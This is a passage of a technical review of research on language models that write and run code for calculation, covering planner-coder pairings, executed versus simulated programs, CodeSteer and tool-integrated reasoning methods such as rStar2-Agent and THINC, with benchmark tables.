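| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 26.10 | 21.20 | 29.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 50.10 | 24.88 | 34.56 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57 | 56.57 | 30.41 | 39.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43 | 53.52 | 29.49 | 37.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | 71.05 | 34.56 | 38.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 72.95 | 36.41 | 40.25 |
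| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 36.87 | 41.17 |

Qwen3-4B solved about 88 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-5.6-Sol as its planner, up from 43. With V4.1-Flash as its planner, it solved only 40.95% of the problems, even though GPT-5.6-Sol and V4.1-Flash scored almost the same when coding directly.

All these scores come from running the models with thinking switched off, which few people would do for hard problems. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives V4-Pro 56.8% on LiveCodeBench without thinking, close to the 53.71% in the Peking study. With thinking on, V4-Pro scores 89.8% at the high setting and 93.5% at the maximum. The report may use a somewhat different set of problems, but the gain of more than 30 points from thinking is much larger than the 18 points V4-Pro gained from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar setting that lets users pay for more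 reasoning. The Peking study doesn't show whether a plan from another model still helps a coder with thinking switched on.

### When a plan helps and when it gets in the way

If the coder always follows the plan, the pair succeeds with probability *p*·*t*, where *p* is the chance that the plan is right and *t* is the chance that the coder writes a working program that follows it. The plan helps only if *p*·*t* is greater than *d*, the coder's success rate in direct generation. V4.1-Flash has a *d* of 0.65, so even with a *t* of 0.9 it needs a planner that is right more than 72% of the time. Qwen3-4B has a *d* of 0.25, so at the same *t* a planner that is right 28% of the time is enough.

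Coders seem to follow wrong plans. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 83 programming contest problems and had an expert check 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model then coded from its own plans. In this small sample, 15 plans were correct (*p* = 0.68), and 12 of those led to a program that passed every test (*t* = 0.8). None of the seven wrong plans did.

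Over all 19 models, planning first made no difference on average (23.1% with the models' own plans, 23.2% without). It helped eight models and hurt ten. R1 gained the most, going from 28.9% to 45.8%. Plans written by the contests' own experts raised the average to 37.7%, so models still failed most of the time even with a correct plan. With expert plans, GPT-5 solved 83.1% of the problems and GPT-4o only 13.3%, so *t* varies widely between coders on contest problems.

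Hadhoud and colleagues also swapped plans between models. Three open coders did at least as well with plans from stronger models as with their own, which agrees with the Peking study.

The quality of the plan matters more than its format. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six coders plans written to the same template by two different models. Compared with direct generation, GPT-5-Mini's plans raised Pass@1 by 4.7 points on average, while plans from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters lowered it by 2.8. GPT-5, the strongest coder, scored slightly lower even with GPT-5-Mini's plans.

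A plan can also be too hard for its coder to follow. Gemma-3-4B did slightly better with V4-Pro's plans than with GPT-5.6-Sol's on both of the Peking study's benchmarks, although GPT-5.6-Sol was the better planner for nearly every larger coder.

More surprisingly, a planner that is better than the coder at programming can still make it worse. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, had Qwen3-32B plan for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 164 short Python problems. Working alone, the planner solved 84.1% and the coder 78.0%, but together they solved 75.6%. In 15 cases, the coder failed a problem that it had solved without help. Seven of these failures had the same cause: the plan suggested a library function, and the coder used it without the line that imports the library. In five others the plan was sound, but the coder introduced a bug while carrying it out. These are translation errors, and a coder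 that chooses its own method avoids many of them. (Miller also counts 14 problems gained, but a net loss of four implies 11.)

Reversing the order worked better. When the coder wrote a program first and then fixed any bugs Qwen3-32B found, the two models solved 87.8% of the problems. That is only six problems more than Qwen3-32B solved alone, and the pair had an advantage, because Miller switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode for reviewing but not for the solo test. On a second benchmark with shorter problem descriptions, reviewing raised the coder's score by just 2.3 points.

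Another way to raise *t* is to train the coder. The Peking researchers fine-tuned three small coders on a million ordinary programming examples that contained no plans from the planners in the study. Training improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of coder, planner and benchmark, worsened them in three and left one unchanged. All three declines were with Gemma-3-4B on LiveCodeBench, where training had also lowered its direct score. So a coder can get better at using a particular planner's plans without training on them.

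The benefits of plans and training partly overlap. On LiveCodeBench, training helped Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solve ten more problems when it worked alone, but only about five more when it had GPT-5.6-Sol's plans.

### From programs to single numbers

A LiveCodeBench program has to give the right output for every test input, including edge cases, within a time limit. A good plan helps largely by choosing a fast enough method and listing those edge cases. A program for a financial question runs once, on one set of figures, so speed hardly matters. The planner mainly has to choose the right formula and inputs, as in the pairing of R1 with Claude. The size of the gains in the Peking study is therefore a poor guide to how much a planner would add on financial questions. The study's benchmarks also don't test whether a system gets the units or rounding of a financial answer right.

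The dependence on the planner's strength probably carries over, because it also appears in mathematics. In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models one- or two-sentence plans for the MATH-500 problems, and the models then solved the problems in text. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Source of the plan | Solved by GPT-4o-mini | Solved by Llama-3B | Solved by Llama-1B |
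|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 73.8 | 42.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 53.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3B | 70.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-1B | 69.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's plans helped all three models, and Llama-1B's hurt all three. Llama-1B did better, at 30.2%, when its own plan stated only the goal of the problem. A weak model may be able to identify what a question asks for but not how to answer it.

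In numerical work, unlike programming, the planner's text may already contain the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning on competition problems with whole-number answers. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the result. When they could continue the reasoning, 88% came before the text stated it. So a second model can build on unfinished reasoning, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it calculated anything unless the researchers first removed the reasoner's results from the text.

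### What a large planner and a small coder cost

The Peking researchers recommend combining a large planner with a much smaller coder. With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.05% on LiveCodeBench, more than GPT-5.6-Sol alone. On Code2Bench, Ministral-3-14B scored 39.78% with the same planner's plans, against 36.87% for GPT-5.6-Sol alone. These leads are only about nine and six problems, so the pairs may not actually be better, but the results are good evidence that a coder of this size can come close to GPT-5.6-Sol's performance. Brain's small coder also came close to GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5's plans. An even smaller coder did worse, at least on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans solved 27 fewer problems than GPT-5.6-Sol alone.

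The study gives no prices, and the saving may be small. The large model still has to read the problem and work out a solution, so the user saves only the price of the code it would have written. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini's plans averaged 380 tokens, roughly the length of a 30-line program. Most numerical questions need a shorter program, so the large model could write the code itself for about the price of the plan.

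If the planner reasons at length, moving the coding to a cheaper model would save even less. By the earlier estimate for R1 and Claude on the Hard financial problems, writing the code takes only about an eighth of the tokens. The arrangement makes more sense for long programs, or when the small model runs on hardware the user already owns.

Lee and colleagues measured costs with GPT-4o-mini as the large model and EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, from the Korean company LG, as the small one. They counted only the fees for GPT-4o-mini, in dollars per million problems.

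| System on MATH-500 | Correct | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one answer | 52.8% | 0 |
| Small model, voting | 65.2% | 0 |
| Large model plans, small model solves | 56.8% | 101 |
| Large model alone | 73.8% | 355 |
| Large model plans and solves | 75.6% | 435 |
| Escalation without plans | 71.2% | 265 |
| Escalation with plans | 74.4% | 212 |

Paying the large model to plan every problem was poor value. The small model did better by answering several times and voting, which cost nothing in fees. The best value came from escalation, which calls the large model only when it seems necessary. The small model first plans and solves the problem eight times. If fewer than about three quarters of the answers agree, the large model writes a plan and the small model tries again. If agreement is still low, the large model solves the problem. Compared with using the large model alone, escalation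 cut fees by 40% at about the same accuracy, but the average wait rose from 1.26 to 2.96 seconds.

*PaT* (2026) applies the same idea to programming. A coder tries the problem first, and the system can call a planner if the attempt fails. Tests show when a program has failed, but financial questions usually come without tests, so a numerical system would have to rely on agreement between answers. If the small model misreads a question the same way every time, its answers agree and the system never calls the planner.

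## Whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it

Comparisons of text with programs, such as those on financial problems, change two things at once. The model writes its solution as code instead of sentences, and an interpreter runs it. Code might help even if nothing runs it, because it forces the model to state every step exactly. In a two-model system, a reasoner that plans in ordinary language would miss any benefit that comes from writing code. If the benefit comes from running code, the reasoner can plan in any form, as long as another model can turn the plan into a working program.

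### Three routes from a question to an answer

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separate the two effects by splitting every solution into a trace and an executor. The trace is the written reasoning, and the executor turns it into an answer. They compare three combinations:

- **Text:** the model reasons in sentences, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
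- **Simulation:** the model writes a Python program, works through it in words and gives the result it expects.
- **Execution:** Python runs the same program that the model wrote for the simulation route.

Going from text to simulation changes only the trace, and going from simulation to execution changes only the executor.

The 40 tasks, which include long arithmetic, sorting, string matching and shortest paths, come from two benchmarks of algorithm problems, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and from the researchers' own collection. Six models attempted each of 1,113 problems three times by each route: two from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash), two from Mistral (Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

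| Tasks | Problems | Text | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Linear-time algorithms (4) | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Quadratic-time algorithms (16) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems (6) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Other algorithms (10) | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
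| All | 1,113 | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |

Writing code without running it added 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the same programs added another 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). For each model, writing code without running it scored within about a point of text, and running the code added between 23 and 37 points.

The gain from execution depends on three quantities. Let *k* be the share of programs that print the right answer, *e* the share of those that the model gets wrong when it simulates them, and *g* the share of the remaining programs for which its simulation still ends in the right answer. Execution then beats simulation by

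*k*·*e* − (1 − *k*)·*g*.

Tong and colleagues measured 33.08% for the first term and 1.61% for the second. With *k* at 48.84%, *e* is about 68% and *g* about 3%. So when a model had written a correct program, it failed to work out the result about two times in three. It almost never got the right answer after writing a faulty program, and in some of the cases where it did, it may have ignored the program and answered the question directly.

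Running code helped a great deal on the arithmetic tasks, which are closest to the problems a reasoner and a code model would split between them. The NP-hard tasks exaggerate the effect of exact calculation because programs could call PuLP, a library for optimization problems. One line of code could then start a search that no model could simulate step by step.

The row of zeros is odd because no model solved any problem in those ten tasks by any route, yet the tasks include sorting, which all six models can surely program. The zeros seem more likely to come from a mismatch between the answers and the format the grading software expected than from a lack of ability. Without these tasks, the averages would be about 19% for text and simulation and 54% for execution.

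Text and simulation could have nearly tied because two effects cancelled out. Writing code may have improved the plan, but code may also have been harder to work through than sentences.

The framework also leaves out a combination that Tong and colleagues did not test, in which a model writes the solution in words and a machine executes it. No interpreter runs ordinary sentences, so another model must first translate them into code, as Claude did for R1. If models plan about equally well in words and code, this approach should get most of the benefit of execution, minus whatever the translation loses.

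### A theorem that treats text as code with extra noise

Tong and colleagues also argue theoretically that code should be no worse than text. In their simplified model, a trace consists of a core *b*, which contains the numbers that determine the answer, and surface features *u*, such as variable names. The answer is *θ*·*b* plus random noise, and the solver predicts it with a linear rule, *a*·*b* + *v*·*u*.

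They assume that code and text have the same core. The surface features of the text are those of the code plus extra variation *η*, which averages zero whatever the core and the code look like. The surface features also reveal nothing about the noise in the answer. If *K* is the part of the expected squared error that depends only on the core, the errors are

code: *K* + E[(*v*·*u*)²]

text: *K* + E[(*v*·*u*)²] + E[(*v*·*η*)²].

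The extra term for text cannot be negative, so every linear rule does at least as well on code as on text.

The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that text is code with added noise. It doesn't explain why the two routes scored the same, because it would also hold if code were far better. It also doesn't address Wang and colleagues' claim that writing code disturbs reasoning, since it assumes that both traces contain the same plan. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions can fail when a program omits something relevant or when the text contains useful information that the program lacks.

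The researchers tested the idea on real models by translating programs back into sentences. A model then answered each question with no help, with a solution from the text route, or with a translated program. The text solutions and the translated programs both helped, with no significant difference between them.

With ten examples in the translation prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with no help, 56.5% with the original text solution and 52.0% with its translation into a program. In six smaller runs with fewer examples, the translation trailed the original by 5.7 to 13.3 points. One possible reason is that a text solution usually contains calculated figures, while a translated program may contain only the steps.

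### Stronger models gain less, if the counts are comparable

The six main models are mostly small or old. Tong and colleagues also ran four other models on a sample of about 350 problems. The table gives the number of correct answers and the total number of answers they counted.

| Model | Text | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
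| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 167 of 350 (47.7%) | 167 of 350 (47.7%) | 159 of 284 (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 104 of 344 (30.2%) | 94 of 350 (26.9%) | 168 of 299 (56.2%) |

The paper concludes that its main result, a larger gain from running code than from writing it, generally holds for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But by the published percentages, Opus gained 21 points from writing code and only 4 from running it.

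Neither reading is safe, because the total number of answers differs between routes. The researchers apparently left out answers that their software could not parse. If the missing answers count as wrong, execution still leads for GPT-5.4 (50.0%) and Qwen3-Coder (48.0%), but Grok's execution score falls to 45.4%, slightly below its text score, and Opus's falls to 30.6%, far below its 49.7% in text. Some answers may have been unreadable because of formatting rather than poor reasoning, so the true figures probably lie between these and the published ones. Even by the published figures, GPT-5.4 gained only about 11 points over text from running code, compared with 32 for the main six.

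### Earlier models simulated their own programs badly

Gao and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2022, when they changed PAL's prompts so that each example program ended with the answer. Codex had to write a program and state its result without running it. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems, only 3.5 percentage points more than when it answered directly.

That test put Codex at a disadvantage, because it had to go from the program to the final number without writing down any intermediate results. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) included a fairer version in which the model also wrote out the value of each variable. The table compares the two studies on GSM8K.

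| Method | Codex, 2022 | text-davinci-003, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 16% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 63% |
| Program, model states only the answer | 23.2% | 22% |
| Program, model also states the variables' values | – | 45% |
| Program, Python runs it | 72.0% | 71% |

Much of the gap in the PAL test came from the missing intermediate work, since writing out the values doubled the score. Simulated programs still scored 18 points lower than ordinary text, whereas Tong's team found the two about equal in 2026. Newer models may be better at tracing code, but the two studies also used very different problems.

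Spelling out the steps helps even when Python does the calculation. When Gao and colleagues asked the model to write the whole calculation as one expression, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. The program-of-thoughts study also found that spelling out the steps helps.

### Chain of Code simulates only what Python cannot run

Li and colleagues designed their method for questions that mix calculation with judgement. One example lists an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks for the number of fruits. The model writes a program that calls the function `is_fruit` on each object and adds up the quantities of the fruits. Nobody has defined that function, so Python stops with an error.

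Chain of Code handles the error as follows:

1. Python tries to run the next line.
2. If the line works, Python updates the variables.
3. If it fails, the model reads the question, the earlier lines and the current values, and writes what the new values should be.
4. Python continues from those values.

The model therefore decides that a peach is a fruit and a violin isn't, while Python does the addition and gets 7. A financial program could likewise leave a judgement to the model, such as whether an expense is a one-off, and still calculate the total exactly.

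The researchers tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

| Method | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 71% | 74% | 72% |
| Program, simulated with variables' values | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| Program, Python only | 80% | 18% | 48% |
| Chain of Code | 95% | 74% | 84% |

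All of the gain over chain of thought came from the algorithmic tasks. The largest difference was on arithmetic problems such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), where the programs scored 100% when Python ran them and 0% when the model simulated them. Chain of thought scored 48%.

The differences were smaller with GPT-4. Without example solutions, it scored 78% with chain of thought, 75% when it simulated its own code and 82% when Python ran the code. Here, too, writing code without running it gave no benefit.

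### When text does better

Running a program doesn't help if the model would have planned better in words. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, looked for such cases. (The lead author is a different Chen from the one who led the program-of-thoughts study.) The team tested six models on 14 tasks in mathematics, logic and planning, but ran OpenAI's o1-preview on only five of the tasks.

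They compared seven existing methods. Four varied the prompt: the bare question, an instruction to use text, an instruction to use code, and an instruction to analyse the question in words and then write code. Two others added a general prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building systems of several models. The last was OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets the model decide whether to write and run code. For each model, no single method was best on every task.

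The table shows some of GPT-4o's scores, in percent. In the Game of 24, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. In BoxLift, it must assign robots to lift heavy boxes in as few steps as possible.

| Task | Text | Code | Analysis, then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting letters in a word | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| GSM-Hard | 80 | 82 | 83 |
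| Geometry problems | 73 | 68 | 74 |
| Questions about dates | 88 | 64 | 72 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 | 83 |
| BoxLift | 57 | 30 | 68 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 11 |

Answering in text beat writing code on nine of the 14 tasks. When GPT-4o analysed the question in words before writing the program, text beat code on only five. GPT-4o-mini showed the same tendency. This supports planning in words before coding, at least on these tasks, though the planning doesn't require a second model. The average over all 14 tasks hardly changed, mainly because the analysis led to much worse programs on one robot-planning task, where the score fell from 37% to 1%.

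On GSM-Hard, using code raised GPT-4o's score by only 2 or 3 points, whereas it had raised Codex's by 38. By 2024, calculation was no longer the main obstacle for GPT-4o on these problems.

A program can leave out information that reasoning in text uses, as one date question shows. Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, and 176 days have passed since then. The task is to find the date one year before today. In text, GPT-4o counted forward to September 12, 2020, and correctly answered September 12, 2019. The program it wrote took the real current date from the computer and subtracted 365 days, without using the 176 days.

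That is a plan error, and a two-line program could have solved the problem. So code is not inherently unsuitable for dates. Gao and colleagues found that Codex scored 11 points higher on date questions with programs than with chain of thought, although they had given it worked examples.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code leaves a model less freedom to reason. They also note that some programs are hard to write. In one BoxLift example, GPT-4o's program went into an infinite loop, while its text answer was at least partly right.

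### Code that only checks a guess

The low scores for the Game of 24 have another cause. When the researchers told models to use code, the models often guessed an equation and wrote a program that only calculated its result. A good program tries every order of the numbers with every combination of operations, which takes a computer an instant.

Asked to make 24 from 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1). Python correctly found that this equals 13, not 24, but the program had no way to search for a better answer. With one of the AutoGen prompts, GPT-4o usually wrote code that searched for a solution, and it scored 88%, compared with 5% when it was just told to use code.

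A similar problem would arise if the code model copied the reasoner's figures into the program as constants, so requiring every answer to come from a program is not enough to prevent calculation errors.

### Larger models that should have used code

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o answered small multiplications in text and used code for very large ones, and it got both right. Its mistakes were on medium-sized multiplications, which it still answered in text. Overall, it wrote code for 77% of the multiplications and got all of those right, but it answered the other 23% in text and got most of them wrong.

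GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, both weaker models, used code sooner and scored 100%. The weaker models also did better on the Game of 24, where GPT-3.5 scored 92%, GPT-4o-mini 62% and GPT-4o 18%. GPT-4o never used code for that task. Chen and colleagues attribute this to larger models' overconfidence in their own reasoning.

GPT-3.5 scored lower than GPT-4o on all 12 other tasks, so the reversal is an exception. But it shows that a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will use a tool when it needs one. A system that always sends the calculation to a code model avoids that decision.

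The researchers tried three ways to improve the choice between code and text without training. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best score any method achieved on that task, then averaged over tasks. Telling Code Interpreter to use code raised GPT-4o's average from 83.5 to 85.7 but lowered the averages of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. When the six models rated their confidence in code and in text and used the higher-rated one, they averaged 69.4, worse than the 77.2 for always using code, though the ratings did help GPT-4o.

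Answering both ways and then having the model combine the results did best, at 79.5. It used about 3,680 tokens per question, compared with 680 for code alone.

### A small model that tells a larger one when to write code

In a follow-up led by the same researcher, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a second model makes the choice. The guide is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the larger model that solves the problem is GPT-4o. Unlike a reasoner, the guide doesn't write the solution steps. It works in up to five rounds:

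1. The guide tells GPT-4o whether to use text or code.
2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer, and an interpreter runs any code.
3. A fixed script checks whether the code contains loops, searches and similar operations, to catch programs that merely restate a guess. GPT-4o also writes a separate program to verify its answer.
4. The guide accepts the answer or gives new advice, such as to switch from code to text.

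To train the guide, Chen and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both roles and kept about 12,000 exchanges that ended in a correct answer. They then used direct preference optimization, the method that trained Brain's planner, on 5,500 pairs of better and worse advice. To reward the guide for reaching the right answer quickly, they gave a right answer in round *i* a score of 15 − *i* and a wrong one a score of −*i*. Advice in an earlier round got the average score of the continuations they sampled from it.

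A wrong answer scores −2 in round 2 but −5 in round 5, so the guide could learn to give up early. The researchers prevented this by using only pairs in which at least one piece of advice had a positive score.

They tested the system on 37 tasks, nine of which were not used to train the guide. Scores are again relative to the best method on each task.

| Method with GPT-4o | Average score |
|---|---|
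| Question alone | 53.3 |
| Analysis, then code, every time | 69.6 |
| Code Interpreter | 70.5 |
| Small trained model chooses text or code once | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 |

Writing code every time accounts for about half of CodeSteer's 33-point gain. Choosing once between text and code adds 8 points, and repeated advice with checks adds almost 9 more. This last gain seems to depend on the checks, because the score fell to 77.3 without the script and to 75.0 without the verifying program. CodeSteer scored higher than o1 (82.7) and DeepSeek-R1 (76.8), which used only text.

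The guide also worked with models it had not trained with. On five tasks, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score from 29.1 to 92.0, Mistral Large's from 31.0 to 59.8 and GPT-3.5's from 8.6 to 42.3. The researchers had picked tasks on which CodeSteer clearly affected GPT-4o's results, so these gains are probably larger than average. Scores fell in a few cases, such as Mistral Large's drop from 60% to 41% on the eight queens puzzle.

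The researchers chose the 37 tasks because they were difficult for GPT-4o, and many are puzzles that a short search program can solve. Mathematical word problems leave much less room for improvement. On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o scored 78% by itself, 77% with CodeSteer and 83% when it analysed each question and then wrote code. On multiplication, CodeSteer raised its score from 11% to 95%, but always writing code gave 100%. When nearly every question needs a calculation, a guide that chooses between text and code seems to add little over always using code.

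## A single model that plans, writes code and reads the results

In tool-integrated reasoning, one model writes some text, runs a program, reads the output and repeats this until it has an answer. Unlike CodeSteer, it doesn't need a second model. It is the main alternative to pairing a reasoner with a code model, because it gets the same exact arithmetic from the interpreter and can also change its plan after seeing a result. But the model can still calculate in text or ignore what its program printed.

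### A loop instead of a handoff

A two-model system works in one direction:

question → reasoning path → program → output.

In tool-integrated reasoning, text (*T*), code (*C*) and output (*O*) alternate:

question → *T*₁ → *C*₁ → *O*₁ → *T*₂ → *C*₂ → *O*₂ → … → answer.

Everything written so far stays in the model's context, so later steps can depend on earlier outputs. Husky's planner also waits for results, but it hands each step to another model.

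In an example from *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model has to find the smallest prime whose square divides *m*⁴ + 1 for some positive whole number *m*, and then the smallest such *m*. It writes a search program, which returns 17 for the prime and 110 for *m*. It then writes a second program to check that 17² divides 110⁴ + 1, gets the output "True" and answers 110.

A reasoner could have described that search in advance. Running code and reading the results is more useful when the model doesn't yet know which formula is right. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case and then ran programs to explore other cases. A one-way system, in which the reasoner never sees the results, has to choose its formula before any code runs.

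In some systems, such as the one in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the interpreter keeps variables and earlier results from one program to the next, so the model can correct or extend a calculation without starting again.

Feedback should also help when a program crashes, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use an interpreter and collected 960 answers to 60 competition problems. Of the 345 correct answers, 39.4% (about 136) contained at least one program that failed. The researchers suggest that error messages made the model reflect and revise its code. But the last program ran without error in only 65.5% of the correct answers. By these figures, the model repaired its code in about 17 of the 136 answers. In the other 119 or so, the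 last program failed too, so the right answer must have come from text or an earlier output.

### When the model overrules its own program

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example in which the model ignored a correct result. The task is to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. If *u* stands for *x*², the squared distance is

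*u* + (½*u* − 9)² = ¼*u*² − 8*u* + 81,

which is smallest at *u* = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but its reasoning in text had led to 18, and it answered 18.

The researchers used a language model to review more than 32,000 answers from models of this kind. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the text and the program's output disagreed, and in more than half of those conflicts the answering model kept its own result. They tested four models on four sets of problems, and in every combination the model ignored correct output in at least 15% of its wrong answers. A one-way handoff rules out this error because it takes the program's output as the final answer.

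Xu and colleagues' remedy keeps the loop but adds a measure of confidence in each program. For a program of *n* tokens, let *P*ᵢ be the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position *i*. The confidence is

(*P*₁ · *P*₂ · … · *P*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If it is above a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to accept the output and answer. Otherwise, it tells the model to think again. This raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points without retraining. The researchers compared thresholds on the same five test sets, so part of the gain may come from tuning if they chose the threshold there.

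Even when a model accepts the output, it can waste effort. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed that DeepSeek-R1 often worked through a calculation in text before running any code, and often rechecked the interpreter's results without code. (This is a different Li from the one who led the Chain of Code study.) The rStar2-Agent model sometimes does the same. In one printed solution, a program adds eight numbers to get 117, and the model then adds them again in text.

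### What training with an interpreter changed

Li and colleagues tried to train these habits away with a method called CoRT. They compared two ways of making training examples. The simpler one adds an instruction to use several Python calls at the start of R1's reasoning. On 100 problems, this raised the share of answers that used code from 50% to 90%. For the other, the researchers inserted hints by hand, suggesting Python when R1 began a tedious calculation and adding a reminder that Python's calculations are accurate when its reasoning expressed doubt about a result. They did this for only 30 problems, then used a model trained on these examples to produce about 800 more.

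The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, in percent. The smaller model also went through reinforcement learning.

| Version | 32 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, text only | 77.5 | 48.1 |
| General hint | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Hints placed by hand | 81.3 | 56.4 |

Placing the hints by hand didn't make the models more accurate than the general hint did, but it made their answers shorter. Compared with text alone, the larger model used about 30% fewer tokens and the smaller one about 50% fewer. In the larger model, the share of code that calculated something new, instead of checking a result from the text, was 51.1% with hand-placed hints and 31.8% with the general hint. (Another passage in the paper implies 17.6% for the general hint.)

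The interpreter probably accounts for little of the small model's gain of 8 to 10 points. DeepScaleR, a text-only model of the same size that was also trained with reinforcement learning, averages 56.3% on the same tests.

Shang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model almost entirely with reinforcement learning. They started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base and first taught it only to follow instructions and call Python. After this stage it solved 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, and after 510 steps of reinforcement learning with an interpreter it solved 80.6%.

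| Model with 14 billion parameters | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rStar2-Agent, 510 steps | Yes | 80.6% | 69.8% | 9,340 |
| DAPO, 2,000 steps | No | 45.2% | 38.1% | – |
| DAPO, improved version, 2,000 steps | No | 50.4% | 42.9% | – |
| Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B | No | 79.3% | 70.4% | 14,748 |

The two DAPO models come from the same base model and went through reinforcement learning in text alone. The 30-point gap on AIME 2024 suggests that the interpreter made learning much easier, although another team trained those models with a different method. The last row better shows what the interpreter adds to a finished model. Alibaba's version, which also learned from worked reasoning examples, is about equally accurate in text. rStar2-Agent's clearest advantage is that its answers are 37% shorter.

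Shang and colleagues rewarded only a correct final answer, so failed programs along the way did not lower the model's reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, about 10% of the programs in its correct solutions kept failing. To reduce this, they had the model write 32 solutions per problem and trained it on 16 of them. They chose mostly cleaner solutions from the correct ones and a random half of the wrong ones. The failure rate then continued to fall, and the answers became shorter and more accurate.

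### THINC takes the text out of the loop

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, published in May 2026, Hwang, Lee and Kang go further. They have three complaints about systems that mix text and code:

1. The model often finishes a derivation in text and runs code only to confirm it.
2. When the model calculates in text, it can copy a wrong number into the next program as a constant, and the interpreter can't detect the mistake.
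3. The code often just repeats an algorithm from the text.

CoRT's results support the first complaint, since nearly half of that model's code still only checked results even after training with hand-placed hints.

Their own system, THINC, allows text only at the beginning:

question → *T*₁ → *C*₁ → *O*₁ → *C*₂ → *O*₂ → … → answer.

*T*₁ is a short strategy without calculations, and each later program builds on earlier outputs. THINC therefore separates reasoning from computation within a single model.

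One example asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. In its opening text, the model rewrites the expression as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1 and decides to try every pair. Its first program prints 70. This is correct because the task amounts to counting the numbers up to 101 that are products of two different factors greater than 1, which are all of them except 1, the 26 primes and the squares 4, 9, 25 and 49.

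The model then wrote four more programs to check a loop, separate odd from even values, count again by another method and list the missing numbers. None of them changed the answer. So THINC still uses code to confirm a finished result, although here a program had also produced that result.

The model can still reason in words in this format, because it can write comments in its code. In the prompt they used to create the training data, Hwang and colleagues told the model to put its reasoning there. In one of the prompt's example solutions, about a coloured grid, a comment states that for a certain size "any block coloring" needs blocks at least 11 cells wide and high. The program checks only whether such blocks are small enough, so the interpreter never tests the claim in the comment.

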